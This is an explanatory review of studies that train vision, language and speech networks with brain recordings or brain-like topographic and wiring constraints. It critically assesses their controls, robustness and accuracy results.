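The best evidence that real brain data matter comes from Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*. They trained VGG-19 to classify greyscale photographs in 200 categories and to predict the responses of 458 neurons in monkey V1. They then tested it on 14 kinds of distortion, such as blur, noise and artificial fog, none of which it had seen in training. Its robustness score was

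score = average over distortions of (its accuracy / the ordinary network's accuracy)

The score was 118% with predicted monkey responses, 109% with the actual recordings and 98% with shuffled predictions. The benefit appeared for nine of the 14 distortions, but not for the weather effects as a group.

On undistorted images, accuracy fell from 49.3% to 46.3% with monkey data and to 44.7% with shuffled data. A network that is worse at recognising clean images is also at a disadvantage on distorted ones. Dividing each score by the network's relative accuracy on clean images gives about 126% for the monkey-trained network and about 108% for the shuffled control. The real data still have a clear advantage after this adjustment, but the shuffled data no longer look useless.

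Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs Using a Deep CCA Neural Data Regularizer*, also found an advantage for real recordings from monkey V1. The networks trained with real and with shuffled recordings were almost equally accurate on clean images, but the one trained with real recordings was more robust to adversarial images. However, the study used only the simple one-step attack described above, which is fairly weak. A network can withstand this attack because the harmful direction is hard to calculate, even if small changes in that direction would still cause errors.

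### Pixels instead of neurons

A shuffled control shows whether the network needs the correct pairing of images and brain responses, but not whether the responses contain anything useful that the images don't. V1 neurons detect simple features, so two images with similar pixels should also produce similar V1 activity.

Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, tested this using Li and colleagues' method. The cosine similarity between the pixels of each pair of images correlated at 0.83 with the similarity in predicted mouse V1 activity. They then trained ResNet-18 with the same neural loss, but replaced the mouse data with pixel similarities.

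Plain pixel similarities helped against random noise and one adversarial attack, but not against adversarial images made for another network. The researchers then simplified the target further:

- 1 if the pixel similarity is above 0.8
- −1 if it is below −0.8
- 0 otherwise

With this target, the network was about as robust to noise and to the two kinds of adversarial image as one trained with mouse data. Neither network was robust to SimBA, an attack that changes an image step by step and keeps any change that lowers the network's confidence in the right answer.

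The simplified target teaches the network to respond almost identically to images that are nearly the same, and to give unrelated responses to most other pairs. This suggests that the method works by teaching the network to ignore small alterations, since a slightly altered photograph is nearly the same as the original. Attias and colleagues also found that their networks relied more on coarse patterns of light and dark and less on fine detail, which protected them best against distortions that mainly affect fine detail. Earlier work had found the same reliance in networks trained with neural data.

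This robustness comes with lower accuracy on clean images. In choosing their settings, the researchers accepted a relative loss of up to 10%, so a network that started at 90% accuracy could fall to 81%.

The pixel control is strong evidence that the benefit in the mouse experiment did not depend on information found only in the brain. Brain-likeness may still have mattered, because pixel similarities resemble V1 similarities, and training on them may also have made the networks more like V1. To test this, researchers would have to measure the brain alignment of the pixel-trained networks and see whether the more aligned ones were more robust.

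The control also covers only one method and one brain area. Attias and colleagues didn't compare their method with co-training on monkey data, where shuffling removed more of the benefit. Safarani and colleagues found that a preference for coarse patterns did not fully explain their network's behaviour, because the network also emphasised edges and the most noticeable parts of a picture. Pixel similarity is less likely to substitute for recordings from higher visual areas such as IT.

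### Human EEG and later visual areas

Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024), in *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness*, used EEG recordings, which are much easier to collect. Ten people had looked at 16,540 photographs of objects while electrodes on their scalps recorded activity over the visual cortex. The researchers trained 24 variants of ResNet-50 to classify the photographs and predict the EEG. They trained each variant on each person's data three times, from different starting points, giving 720 networks. They then tested the networks with stronger adversarial attacks than Pirlot and colleagues had used.

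The gains in robustness were modest but consistent. Networks that predicted the EEG better also tended to be more robust, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.61 depending on the attack. The link was strongest for activity about a tenth of a second after the picture appeared. It was also stronger for electrodes towards the boundary between the occipital and parietal lobes than for those over the earliest visual areas, which suggests that later stages of vision may be more useful.

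However, training on shuffled EEG or random numbers also improved robustness. Real EEG helped most, but the researchers illustrate this with their most robust network. Choosing a network because it did well with real EEG could exaggerate the advantage over the controls.

Guo and colleagues also describe work by Dapello and colleagues, who trained networks on recordings from monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex. The networks became more robust to adversarial images and made errors more like those of humans. A comparison with pixel similarities would be particularly informative, because IT represents objects in a way that pixels do not.

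There may be a limit to how much robustness a network can learn from neurons. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) raises the possibility that engineers have already matched the brain's robustness without copying it.

A good match with the brain doesn't guarantee robustness either. *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) tested networks that accurately predicted fMRI responses in brain areas selective for faces, bodies and places. Image changes too small for people to notice could drastically alter the predicted responses. Adversarially trained networks predicted brain activity about as well as standard ones, but small changes affected their predictions much less.

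Robustness may even cause brain-likeness. Gokce and colleagues gave a ResNet-152 ten epochs of adversarial training after its normal training on ImageNet. It then matched brain recordings better than the standard version, although it had not been trained on brain data. This result comes from only one network, and Linsley and colleagues found no such advantage for robust networks in monkey IT. But it offers another explanation for the correlation in the EEG study, since anything that makes a network more robust might also help it predict brain activity.

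There is fairly good evidence that neural regularisation makes some vision networks more robust, most of it from experiments with small images. The evidence that the improvement requires brain data is much weaker. Adversarial training is still far more effective against the attacks it targets.

### Accuracy on ordinary images

Some early experiments found that ordinary accuracy improved. In *Improved object recognition using neural networks trained to mimic the brain's statistical properties* (2019), Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues trained networks to match the similarity structure of monkey V1 while learning CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. Accuracy rose modestly across different architectures and training settings. But random data with the same statistical properties as the recordings also improved accuracy.

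Later results are mixed:

| Network and study | Task only | With brain data | With shuffled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORnet-Z, Pirlot and colleagues | 47.4% | 52.3% | Within 0.4 points of brain data |
| ResNet-50, Pirlot and colleagues | 68.1% | 68.6% | Not reported |
| VGG-19, Safarani and colleagues | 49.3% | 46.3% | 44.7% |
| ViT-S, Gokce and colleagues | 78.3% | 76.9% | Not reported |

The largest gain was in CORnet-Z, a simple network with one convolutional layer for each of V1, V2, V4 and IT. Shuffled data produced at least nine-tenths of that gain, and random numbers gave a similar result. The neural loss probably helped mainly by preventing overfitting, as many regularisers do. ResNet-50 was already much more accurate and gained at most half a point. Giving the neural loss more weight made ResNet-50 less accurate than it was without that loss.

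Gokce and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, using networks already trained on ImageNet. Further ordinary training eventually stops improving alignment, so they tested whether brain data could raise it further. They first fitted a regression to predict the recordings from each network's activity. They then froze the regression and adjusted the network to improve the predictions, alternating between brain data and ImageNet images to preserve the network's ability to classify. They did this separately with six sets of fMRI, EEG, MEG and electrode recordings.

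On average, the alignment of ViT-S, a small vision transformer, rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points. Its accuracy fell with all six datasets. Average alignment also rose and average accuracy fell for two larger transformers and two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt-S and ResNet-50. The largest rise in alignment was from 0.539 to 0.547. For the two convolutional networks, though, the changes in alignment on individual datasets were often negligible or negative.

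These gains were small but extended beyond the recordings used for training. Alignment rose by about 0.011 on new images from the same dataset and by 0.005 on datasets from a different kind of recording. As a control, the researchers shuffled the pairing of images and recordings before tuning. Alignment was then substantially lower, even on other datasets, so the improvement depended on information about how brains respond to images.

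The researchers report how the permutation control affected alignment but not how it affected accuracy, so it doesn't explain the loss of accuracy. Becoming more brain-like may have made the networks worse at classifying, or any second objective may have interfered with what they had already learned. Measuring the accuracy of the networks from the permutation control and tuning another copy on ImageNet alone for the same length of time would both help to separate these explanations.

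The trade-off may also be specific to this method, since Linsley and colleagues' harmonizer, which used human judgements of which image regions were important, improved alignment without reducing accuracy. Because alignment rose by less than 0.01, the experiment can't show what a much closer match would do. But there is little evidence so far that training on brain recordings improves ordinary image classification. The clearest gains came from small networks that improved almost as much with scrambled data.

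## Removing brain alignment from language models

If brain alignment helps a network, removing it should make the network perform worse. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva fine-tuned three language models to keep predicting words while losing the ability to predict brain activity. The altered models did worse than a control on a large set of language tests. Merlin and Toneva conclude that language models need brain alignment for linguistic competence. But their control does not rule out the simpler explanation that the training removed information useful to any language model, whether or not a brain uses it too.

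### Training a model to lose its match with the brain

The three models were BERT, which fills in hidden words, and GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which predict the next word. The brain data came from two fMRI datasets. In one, eight people read a chapter of a Harry Potter book, one word every half second, while the scanner took 1,211 images of each person's brain. In the other, six people read 11 stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, a storytelling programme, while the scanner took 4,028 images per person. The researchers trained separate versions of each model for each participant.

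They couldn't simply delete the part of a model that matches the brain, because the relevant information is spread through its activity. They used gradient reversal, in which two parts of a network train against each other:

1. The model processes about ten seconds' worth of story text. An added layer, the brain head, uses the model's activity to predict how strongly each voxel in the reader's language regions responded.
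2. The training program measures the error and calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect that error.
3. The brain head's weights change in the direction that reduces the error, so the head gets better at finding information about the brain.
4. Before the gradient reaches the model itself, a reversal layer flips its sign. The model's weights therefore change in the direction that makes the brain head's predictions worse.
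5. The cycle repeats. The head looks for any remaining information about the brain, and the model changes so as to hide or erase it.

The gradient for word prediction reaches the model without any reversal. The two parts of the loss are

total loss = 0.1 × word loss + 10 × brain loss

brain loss = −(average over voxels of r²)

where r is the correlation between a voxel's predicted and actual responses. The reversal affects only the model, so the two sets of weights change roughly as follows:

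change in brain head ∝ −10 × gradient of brain loss

change in model ∝ −0.1 × gradient of word loss + 10 × gradient of brain loss

Squaring r matters because predictions with a correlation of −1 contain as much information as predictions with a correlation of 1, and differ only in sign. With r², alignment is lowest when the correlation is zero.

The weights of 0.1 and 10 offset a large difference in size between the two losses. If the word loss were 3 and the typical correlation 0.2, the terms would contribute 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and 10 × 0.2² = 0.4. Merlin and Toneva chose the 0.1 by comparing the sizes of the losses before fine-tuning.

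A model could make its brain head inaccurate without losing much information, for example by changing its activity faster than the head can adapt. The researchers therefore fitted a new regression after training and tested it on held-out parts of the story. This is a good check, but it covers only the model's last layer and only information that a linear regression can find.

### A control trained on permuted scans

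Gradient reversal might damage a model for reasons unrelated to the brain. To account for this, Merlin and Toneva trained a "brain-preserving" control with the same text, losses and reversal layer, but shuffled the brain scans so that they no longer matched the words. The control kept its brain alignment because there was no real link between text and scans for its brain head to learn.

The researchers compared a participant's models only if the misaligned model predicted brain activity significantly worse than the control did and the two models did not differ significantly at predicting words.

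Some exclusions make sense, since a failed removal can't show the effect of removal. But the participants who remain are those for whom the reversal changed the model most, and a model that changes more may also lose more unrelated information. The word-prediction condition is also fairly weak, because a non-significant difference doesn't establish that two models are equally good. The researchers tested word prediction only on held-out parts of the same stories, so they could have missed damage to the models' handling of other kinds of text.

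### Results on more than 200 datasets

The language tests came from Holmes, a benchmark of more than 200 datasets covering morphology (the forms of words), syntax, semantics, reasoning and discourse. One test contrasts "A sketch of lights does not appear" with "A sketch of lights do not appear". For each dataset, the researchers trained a small classifier to find the right answer from the language model's internal activity. They repeated this six times with different random seeds and counted one model as better than the other only when its scores were significantly higher.

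Averaged over the three models and two sets of stories, the control won significantly more often than the misaligned models. The separate results varied:

| Model and stories | Participants whose models lost alignment | Overall advantage of the control | Areas with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Harry Potter | 7 of 8 | p < 0.001 | All five |
| BERT, Moth | 6 of 6 | p < 0.01 | Syntax, semantics |
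| GPT-2, Harry Potter | 7 of 8 | p = 0.055 | None |
| GPT-2, Moth | 3 of 6 | Not consistent | None |
| Llama, Harry Potter | 7 of 8 | p < 0.001 | Syntax, semantics |
| Llama, Moth | Unclear | p < 0.001 | Syntax, morphology |

Some participant counts are inconsistent. For BERT and Harry Potter, a figure shows seven participants whose models lost alignment, but the main text gives six who met both conditions, perhaps because one pair differed in word prediction. For Llama and the Moth stories, a caption gives eight participants, but the dataset has six.

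The GPT-2 results are the weakest. The Harry Potter difference was in the expected direction and its p-value of 0.055 just missed the usual 0.05 threshold, so it is hardly evidence against the claim. With the Moth stories, the reversal lowered alignment for only three people, and the language results were inconsistent too. We would expect roughly this pattern if losing alignment caused the damage, but also if a more effective reversal erased more of everything.

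Merlin and Toneva emphasise syntax and semantics, but the averaged results don't show that these areas suffered most, because none of the differences in the five areas remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Holmes also has few datasets on discourse and some other topics, so losses there are harder to detect.

The win rate measures how often one model beat another, but not by how much. A control that won by half a percentage point on every dataset would have a perfect win rate. An engineer deciding whether alignment matters would want to know how much performance drops without it.

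The drop was in how well classifiers could read information out of the models' activity. The misaligned models in the comparison were about as good as the control at their own task, predicting words, because the researchers selected them for that. So a language model can apparently lose much of its linear match with the brain and still predict the words of a story about as well as before. This counts against the strongest reading of "necessary", though the models may have lost information they would need for other tasks.

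### What the reversal removes

Reversal with permuted scans did less damage than reversal with real ones, so reversal alone does not explain all the damage. But the two models differ in more than their resemblance to the brain. With real scans, the gradient consistently targets particular information in the text, which the model then loses, whereas permuted scans give it no such information to target, so the control model loses little.

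Suppose some voxels respond more strongly to longer sentences. A model that represents sentence length will predict those voxels, and gradient reversal will push it to stop representing sentence length. Holmes includes sentence length among its syntactic tests, so the model's score will fall. The same would happen if the researchers replaced the scans with word counts. The argument also applies to more interesting properties, such as word meaning, which the brain responds to and a language model needs regardless of what the brain does.

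Merlin and Toneva could reply that brain alignment means sharing such information with the brain, so removing it is the right intervention. On that definition, they can reasonably conclude only that some of the information that predicts brain activity is useful for language tests. It doesn't follow that a model benefits from organising that information as a brain does, or that a more brain-like model would do better. Useful information could raise both the alignment score and the test scores, which is the common-factor account.

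### Simple features in alignment scores

How much this objection matters depends on what alignment scores measure. Feghhi and Hadidi examined recordings of people reading short passages one sentence at a time. They tested how much of the brain activity predicted by a language model they could also predict from simpler features:

share accounted for = 1 − (R²_both − R²_simple) / R²_model

R² is the share of variation in brain activity that a set of features predicts. If a language model predicts 4% of the variation, simple features predict 3%, and the two together predict 4.2%, the model adds 1.2 percentage points to what the simple features predict. The simple features therefore account for 1 − 1.2/4 = 70% of what the model predicts.

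For GPT2-XL, a large version of GPT-2, sentence length and position in the passage accounted for 39% of the match with brain recordings in one experiment and 61% in another. Adding static word embeddings, which represent a word by the same list of numbers in every context, raised these shares to 81% and 90%. Most of the match on these recordings therefore didn't require the model's ability to interpret words in context, although the researchers had replaced pronouns with the nouns they referred to.

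They also worked out how an untrained model can represent sentence length. One of its internal functions turns numbers that average zero into numbers with a positive average, so adding up the activity for every word gives a larger total for longer sentences.

*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to 45 models and three datasets. Position, word rate (the number of words per brain measurement) and, where they helped, static embeddings accounted for more than 80% of what GPT2-XL predicted in each dataset. In the passage-reading data, adding GPT2-XL to these features significantly improved predictions in only about 3.4% of voxels. When the researchers kept neighbouring recordings together while dividing the data, language models that predicted words better were no longer reliably better aligned with the brain.

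The brain alignment that word position explains may not all be an artefact. In one of the datasets, electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded activity that builds up over a sentence, probably as readers put its meaning together. A feature that encodes only word position will predict this activity, but a feature that tracks the developing meaning might too, and these recordings can't distinguish between the two.

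In *Open reviews*, Nastase (2025) agreed that the criticism undermines some influential results but warned against applying it to the whole field. The three datasets have only ten, five and five participants, and much of the text is short and artificial. Two earlier studies had found a link between word prediction and alignment, one with about 100 people and the other with a few people who each listened to five hours of stories. Several laboratories already controlled for features such as word rate. Nastase also suggested that the method used to select language voxels might favour simple features, because it picks regions with uniformly high activity during sentences. The published version of the critique limits its conclusions to the three datasets. Of 28 studies that used other data, Hadidi and colleagues found only one that mixed neighbouring recordings between training and test sets.

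Merlin and Toneva avoided the worst of these problems by using longer, more natural stories and holding out continuous stretches of them. But natural stories still contain simple features. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) covers three such datasets. Language-model features improved on a baseline of nuisance variables in 5,819 of 11,232 comparisons, but only 67 of 432 cases passed a stricter test that included matched controls.

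*Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes a model trained only on written text that predicts activity in the auditory cortex, which processes sound. It can do this because words with more letters usually have more speech sounds. When Toneva's team removed information about word length from the model, it could no longer predict this activity.

The design of the Harry Potter experiment rules out variation in one simple feature, word rate. Each word lasted half a second and each scan covers two seconds, so every scan covers four words. The length and frequency of those words can still vary. In the Moth data, the words followed the timing of the original audio, so word rate could vary as well.

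### A sharper control

A fairer control would also remove information that the model actually holds. Researchers could replace the brain scans with another target that the original model predicts equally well, then use gradient reversal to remove the information that predicts it. Suitable targets include the activity of a different language model, static word embeddings and the sounds of the story read aloud.

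The targets would need to match the scans in other ways too. Researchers could combine the non-brain features into as many artificial voxels as there are real ones, smooth them over time as blood flow smooths fMRI, and add noise until the model predicted both sets equally well. They would then train both models until each had become worse at predicting its own targets by the same amount, and check that the two still predicted words in unfamiliar text equally well.

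If removing brain information harmed performance more than removing other, equally predictable information, that would be evidence that something about the brain's representations is particularly useful. If the harm were similar, the original result would mainly show that language models perform worse when they lose information about language. The comparison would need several kinds of information, because the result could depend on which was removed. For example, removing word meanings might do more harm than removing brain alignment, while removing the pitch of a speaker's voice might do almost none.

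In a complementary experiment, researchers could first subtract from the brain scans everything that word length, word rate, position and static embeddings can predict, then train the model to lose only its match with what remained. If the language scores still fell, simple features could not explain the loss. Researchers could also train the model to lose only the simple features, to see how much of the damage that would cause.

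### Tuning text models towards the brain

Merlin and Toneva also trained "brain-tuned" models to match the brain more closely, with no reversal layer and a brain loss that rewarded a positive correlation. The brain-tuned versions of all three models had significantly higher win rates than the brain-preserving control for both sets of stories.

However, the control is not well matched to this experiment. It was trained on permuted scans with reversed gradients, while the brain-tuned models were trained on real scans with ordinary gradients. If the reversal damaged the control, the brain-tuned models would do better even if the brain data hadn't helped them. The GPT-2 results give some reason to suspect this. With the Harry Potter data, the brain-tuned version matched the brain significantly better than the control for only two participants, yet it beat the control on the language tests with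 p < 0.001. The experiment needed a control tuned on permuted scans with ordinary gradients.

Comparing the tuned models with the original pretrained models avoids the damaged control. The tuned models won significantly more often in four of the six cases, namely Llama with both sets of stories, plus BERT and GPT-2 with the Moth stories. Tuning BERT and GPT-2 with Harry Potter gave no significant overall advantage. When the researchers averaged all six cases, no single area of language showed a significant gain. Unlike the originals, the tuned models had also trained on the text of the stories, so the four wins don't isolate the effect of the brain data.

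*Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* (Xiao, Du and Lin, 2026) reports that fMRI signals recorded while people reason deductively can directly improve a language model's representations. Here too, a source other than brain recordings might have supplied the same information.

### Speech models and non-brain targets

Brain-tuning experiments with speech models have used better controls. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) fine-tuned three speech models to predict fMRI responses from eight people, who had each listened to 6.4 hours of Moth stories. The models were Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and Whisper's audio encoder, each with about 90 million parameters.

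For Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT, alignment with the brain's later language regions rose by about 30% on a story that the researchers had held out. It did not rise significantly for Whisper, or in the primary auditory regions for any model. To test whether simple sound features explained the match, the researchers removed what those features could predict from each model's activity and measured the drop in alignment:

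impact = 100 × (original alignment − remaining alignment) / original alignment

After brain-tuning, this impact was smaller in the later language regions for all three models, so their match with the brain depended less on features such as individual speech sounds.

Brain-tuning also made the models better at tasks such as recognising speech, identifying words and detecting which speech sounds a recording contains. The exception was recognising emotion, where one model improved slightly and the other two got slightly worse. In vision, by contrast, brain-tuning slightly reduced the accuracy of large networks.

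The researchers compared brain-tuning with four alternatives:

| Training target | Result on the tasks |
|---|---|
| fMRI recordings shuffled in blocks | Generally worse than the original model |
| The story audio alone | About the same as the original model |
| Activity of a larger speech model | As good as or better than the original, but generally worse than brain-tuning |
| Activity of text models (GPT-2 and Llama-2) | Better than the original on two tasks |

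The shuffled recordings show that the benefit depends on matching each brain response to the right part of the story. The audio control rules out extra exposure to the stories as the cause. The larger speech model is close to the sharper control missing from the removal experiment, because it provides a real, learnable target without brain data. Moussa and colleagues found that brain data generally worked better, which is the best evidence here that brain recordings contain something useful that another speech model lacks.

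However, the text models also improved performance on the two tasks where brain-tuning helped most, detecting speech sounds and classifying sentence types. The researchers take this as a sign that brain-tuning adds knowledge of meaning, which speech models often lack. If they are right, the brain data may have helped because they contain information about meaning, which a text model could also supply.

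Brain-tuning greatly improved Whisper's task scores but did not significantly increase its alignment with the later language regions. Greater alignment with those regions therefore can't explain the improvement, unless the alignment score doesn't capture the relevant change.

In a follow-up study, Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, trained each model on brain recordings from three people together. Alignment rose by up to 50%, and it also improved for people outside the training group. With about a fifth of a new person's data, the tuned models could predict that person's brain activity as well as the original models could with all of it. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that language models tuned on fMRI became better at predicting recordings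 from electrodes on the brain's surface. The tuned models seem to learn something general about how brains respond to language that isn't specific to one person or recording method.

Moussa and Toneva also increased the amount of brain data and tracked performance on the two tasks that had benefited most. Performance rose with more data until it matched that of a speech model tuned on Llama-2's activity, but did not clearly exceed it. Tuning on Llama-2 did not produce the same growth in brain alignment, so two models can perform similarly on these tasks with different degrees of brain alignment. Brain recordings may give a speech model useful information about meaning, but tuning on a text model offers a similar benefit and doesn't require brain recordings.

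## Spatial maps and modules in networks with limited resources

The experiments described so far changed the information in a network's activity. Others give the network a more brain-like layout, with topographic maps or structural modules. These networks are often easier to compress and sometimes more robust to noise, but rarely more accurate than ordinary networks. It is also hard to tell whether the layout itself helps, because the limits that produce it can make a network more efficient in other ways.

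### Why brains have maps and modules

A connection between two neurons takes up space, and the brain uses energy to build it, maintain it and send signals along it. Long connections need more space and energy than short ones. If cells that exchange a lot of information lie close together, most connections can be short, which favours both maps and modules. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) cites evidence that the length of the brain's wiring is close to the minimum possible. Brains still keep some long-range connections and densely connected hubs, probably because these let distant regions exchange information quickly.

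*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) examines this trade-off in a model based on the measured wiring of a fruit fly's visual system. Some randomly rewired versions of the model were more accurate than the original, but they had many more long-range connections and so needed much more wiring. The real circuit came close to the best accuracy possible with the amount of wiring a fly has, so its layout seems to be a good design for an animal with limited wiring.

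Long connections carry no penalty in an ordinary artificial network, so researchers who want a brain-like map have to create one. They can do this after training by arranging the units on a surface so that similar ones are neighbours. This leaves the network's calculations unchanged, so the map can't improve its answers. Researchers can also train the network to form a map. Shuffling the units' positions afterwards would destroy that map without changing any answers, so any benefit of such training must come from how it changes the weights.

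### How TopoLoss produces a map

*TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Murty, 2025) introduced TopoLoss, a training method that works with both convolutional networks and transformers. It arranges a layer's units in a rectangle called a cortical sheet. Each unit has one weight for each input, so the layer's weights for a single input can be drawn as a picture, with each weight at its unit's place on the sheet. A layer with 500 inputs has 500 such pictures.

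TopoLoss blurs each picture by shrinking it to a third of its height and width and then enlarging it again. It rewards the network if the blurred copy resembles the original:

L_topo = −(1/N) × Σ (C_i · C′_i) / (‖C_i‖ ‖C′_i‖)

C_i is one picture, C′_i is its blurred copy and N is the number of pictures. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if blurring changes nothing. The minus sign makes the loss fall as similarity rises. The total loss is

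L_total = L_training + τ × L_topo

where τ sets how much the map counts compared with the task.

As a simplified example, suppose six units in a row have the weights 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 for some input. Replacing each group of three with its average leaves the weights unchanged, so the similarity is 1. If the weights are instead 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, the averages are 1/3 and −1/3, and the similarity is 1/3. Training therefore favours the first pattern, in which neighbouring units respond similarly to the input.

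TopoLoss is inspired by the way a developing brain prunes connections it doesn't need, but it doesn't remove any connections or penalise their length. It imitates a result of economical wiring without limiting the wiring itself. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), which puts vision, hearing and language on a single sheet, also calls its smoothness loss a proxy for wiring cost.

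### The cost in accuracy

Deb and colleagues compared TopoLoss with TDANN, an earlier method for producing topography. They induced maps at eight places in a ResNet-18, as in TDANN, and compared each network with a version without maps. Performance on ImageNet fell by 3% with TopoLoss and by 6% with TDANN. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the TopoLoss network learned from labelled images and the TDANN network from unlabelled ones.

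With τ at its highest setting of 50, accuracy dropped by 25%, compared with 41% for another earlier method, LLCNN-G. It is unclear from the paper's main text whether these figures are percentage points or proportions of the original accuracy. If an ordinary network scored 70%, a drop of 25 points would leave 45%, while a drop of a quarter would leave 52.5%. For the 3% drop, the two readings would differ by less than a point.

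A larger network can make up for the lost accuracy. With τ at 1, a topographic ResNet-50 was about as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-18. Topography reduced performance less in language models. On BLiMP, which tests whether models prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, topographic versions of GPT-Neo matched the ordinary version, and those of NanoGPT came close.

*Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that a strong topographic loss lowered a small vision transformer's accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, from 61.2% to 59.6%. Zhou, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TDSNNs*, report no drop in ImageNet accuracy for spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses as neurons do. Inducing a map apparently need not reduce accuracy, but none of these studies found that it improved a network's performance on ImageNet.

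### Compression and simpler activity

Deb and colleagues tested two ways of compressing their trained networks. When they pruned the networks by setting the smallest weights to zero, the topographic networks lost less performance than ordinary ones in both vision and language. They also downsampled the sheets of weights, as one would shrink a photograph. Shrinking GPT-Neo's topographic layers by 80% cut the whole model by 19%, from 125.6 million parameters to 102.3 million. The topographic versions largely kept their performance after downsampling, especially those with the strongest maps.

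The downsampling test gives the topographic models a built-in advantage, because TopoLoss trains their weights to change little when shrunk and enlarged. In an ordinary network, neighbouring positions on the sheet hold unrelated units, so shrinking the sheet mixes unrelated weights. A fairer test would compare the smaller topographic model with an ordinary GPT-Neo pruned to 102.3 million parameters, or with a model of that size trained from scratch.

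Pruning is a fairer test because it ignores the layout, but a smaller drop in accuracy doesn't always mean a better compressed network. If pruning lowers an ordinary network's accuracy from 70% to 62% and a topographic network's from 62% to 58%, the topographic network loses less but is still less accurate. It may also be easy to compress because it wasn't using its full capacity. Truong and Hasson (2025) point out in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through Weight Similarity* that making units similar creates redundancy, which allows aggressive pruning.

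Topographic networks also have simpler activity. Deb and colleagues measured its effective dimensionality:

ED = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

where λ_i is the amount of variation in each independent direction. If activity varies equally in four directions, ED is 4. If the amounts are 9, 1, 1 and 1, ED is 144 / 84, or about 1.7, because one direction dominates. Across the networks, smoother maps went with lower dimensionality, while accuracy showed no significant relationship with it. This suggests that the topographic training lowers dimensionality directly, and not by making the network worse at its task.

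However, lower dimensionality is not an advantage in itself. Deb and colleagues say that models with lower dimensionality predict higher visual cortex better, but the paper they cite for this is titled *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*.

The 2026 vision transformer study measured the simplicity of each network's activity with a sparse autoencoder, which describes that activity as a combination of separate features. The topographic network needed 11% fewer active features than the ordinary one. But across all nine networks, accuracy accounted for 72% of the variation in the number of active features, so the topographic network's activity may have been simpler partly because the network had learned less. The researchers acknowledge that they still need to compare networks of equal accuracy.

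The map brought related units together. Clusters of neighbouring units were 2.79 times as good as random sets of units at reproducing the network's response to a class of object, but individual units did not become more specialised.

### Robustness to noise

Truong and Hasson tested whether topographic training makes small convolutional networks more robust. They arranged one layer of 121 units in an 11 × 11 grid and compared two extra losses. One gave neighbouring units similar incoming weights, and the other made them respond similarly to images. They trained ten networks at each of six strengths of each loss, plus ten ordinary networks, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and CIFAR-10.

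They then added noise to the weights between the grid and the output. On MNIST, accuracy fell by 5–10% in the networks with similar weights and by 10–20% in those with similar responses. The networks with similar weights were also more robust to the noise than ordinary networks on both sets of images.

The advantage over ordinary networks was less clear when the noise was in the images. The weight-based networks matched or beat them at the strongest setting, after the researchers adjusted for accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the weight-based loss reduced clean accuracy from 78% to between 74% and 77%, depending on its strength. On MNIST, the weakest setting slightly improved accuracy. Modest topographic regularisation can make a network's weights more tolerant of noise with little loss of accuracy, but better handling of noisy images may require a stronger constraint.

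Only the weight-based loss produced a smooth map. The response-based loss made some pairs of units almost identical and left others unrelated, which gave the grid a striped pattern. The two losses also changed the weights in different ways, so the smooth map may not be why the networks trained with the weight-based loss were more robust. Truong and Hasson cite other studies in which making units similar improved robustness without any map.

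A matched control could give each unit eight "neighbours" chosen at random from anywhere in the layer. Training would still reward neighbours for having similar weights, but the units could not form a smooth map on the grid. If these networks were just as robust as those with a map, the benefit would come from similarity among units rather than their arrangement on the grid.

### Recurrent networks that pay for wiring

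Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023) penalised connections in their networks directly, and the networks became modular. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *AI system self-organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* (2023) reports that the networks developed some characteristics and tactics also found in human brains. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024) describe and extend this method in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*.

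The networks are recurrent, which means that the units' outputs feed back into the network at the next time step, so it can hold information over time. The researchers gave 100 units fixed places in a box 5 units long, 5 wide and 4 high. For 20 time steps, the network saw a goal in one corner of a grid. After a delay of 10 steps, it saw two options and had to choose the one nearer the goal. The loss was

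L_total = L_task + γ × Σ |W_ij × D_ij × C_ij|

W_ij is the weight of the connection between units i and j, D_ij is the distance between them, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. C_ij, called communicability, is higher if many routes through the network link the two units. If two connections are equally strong and have the same communicability, one that is four times as long adds four times as much to the penalty.

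Sheeran and colleagues also trained control networks with L1 regularisation, a simpler penalty (γ × Σ |W_ij|) that discourages large weights regardless of distance. These networks became more modular during training too, but less so than the networks whose penalty depended on distance. They found the same difference in spiking networks trained to recognise spoken digits.

*Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) also reports that modularity rose somewhat under regularisation in networks without a distance cost. In those networks it peaked at a moderate penalty, while in networks with a distance cost it kept rising as the penalty grew. So a general pressure to use fewer or weaker connections can produce some modularity, and a distance cost produces more.

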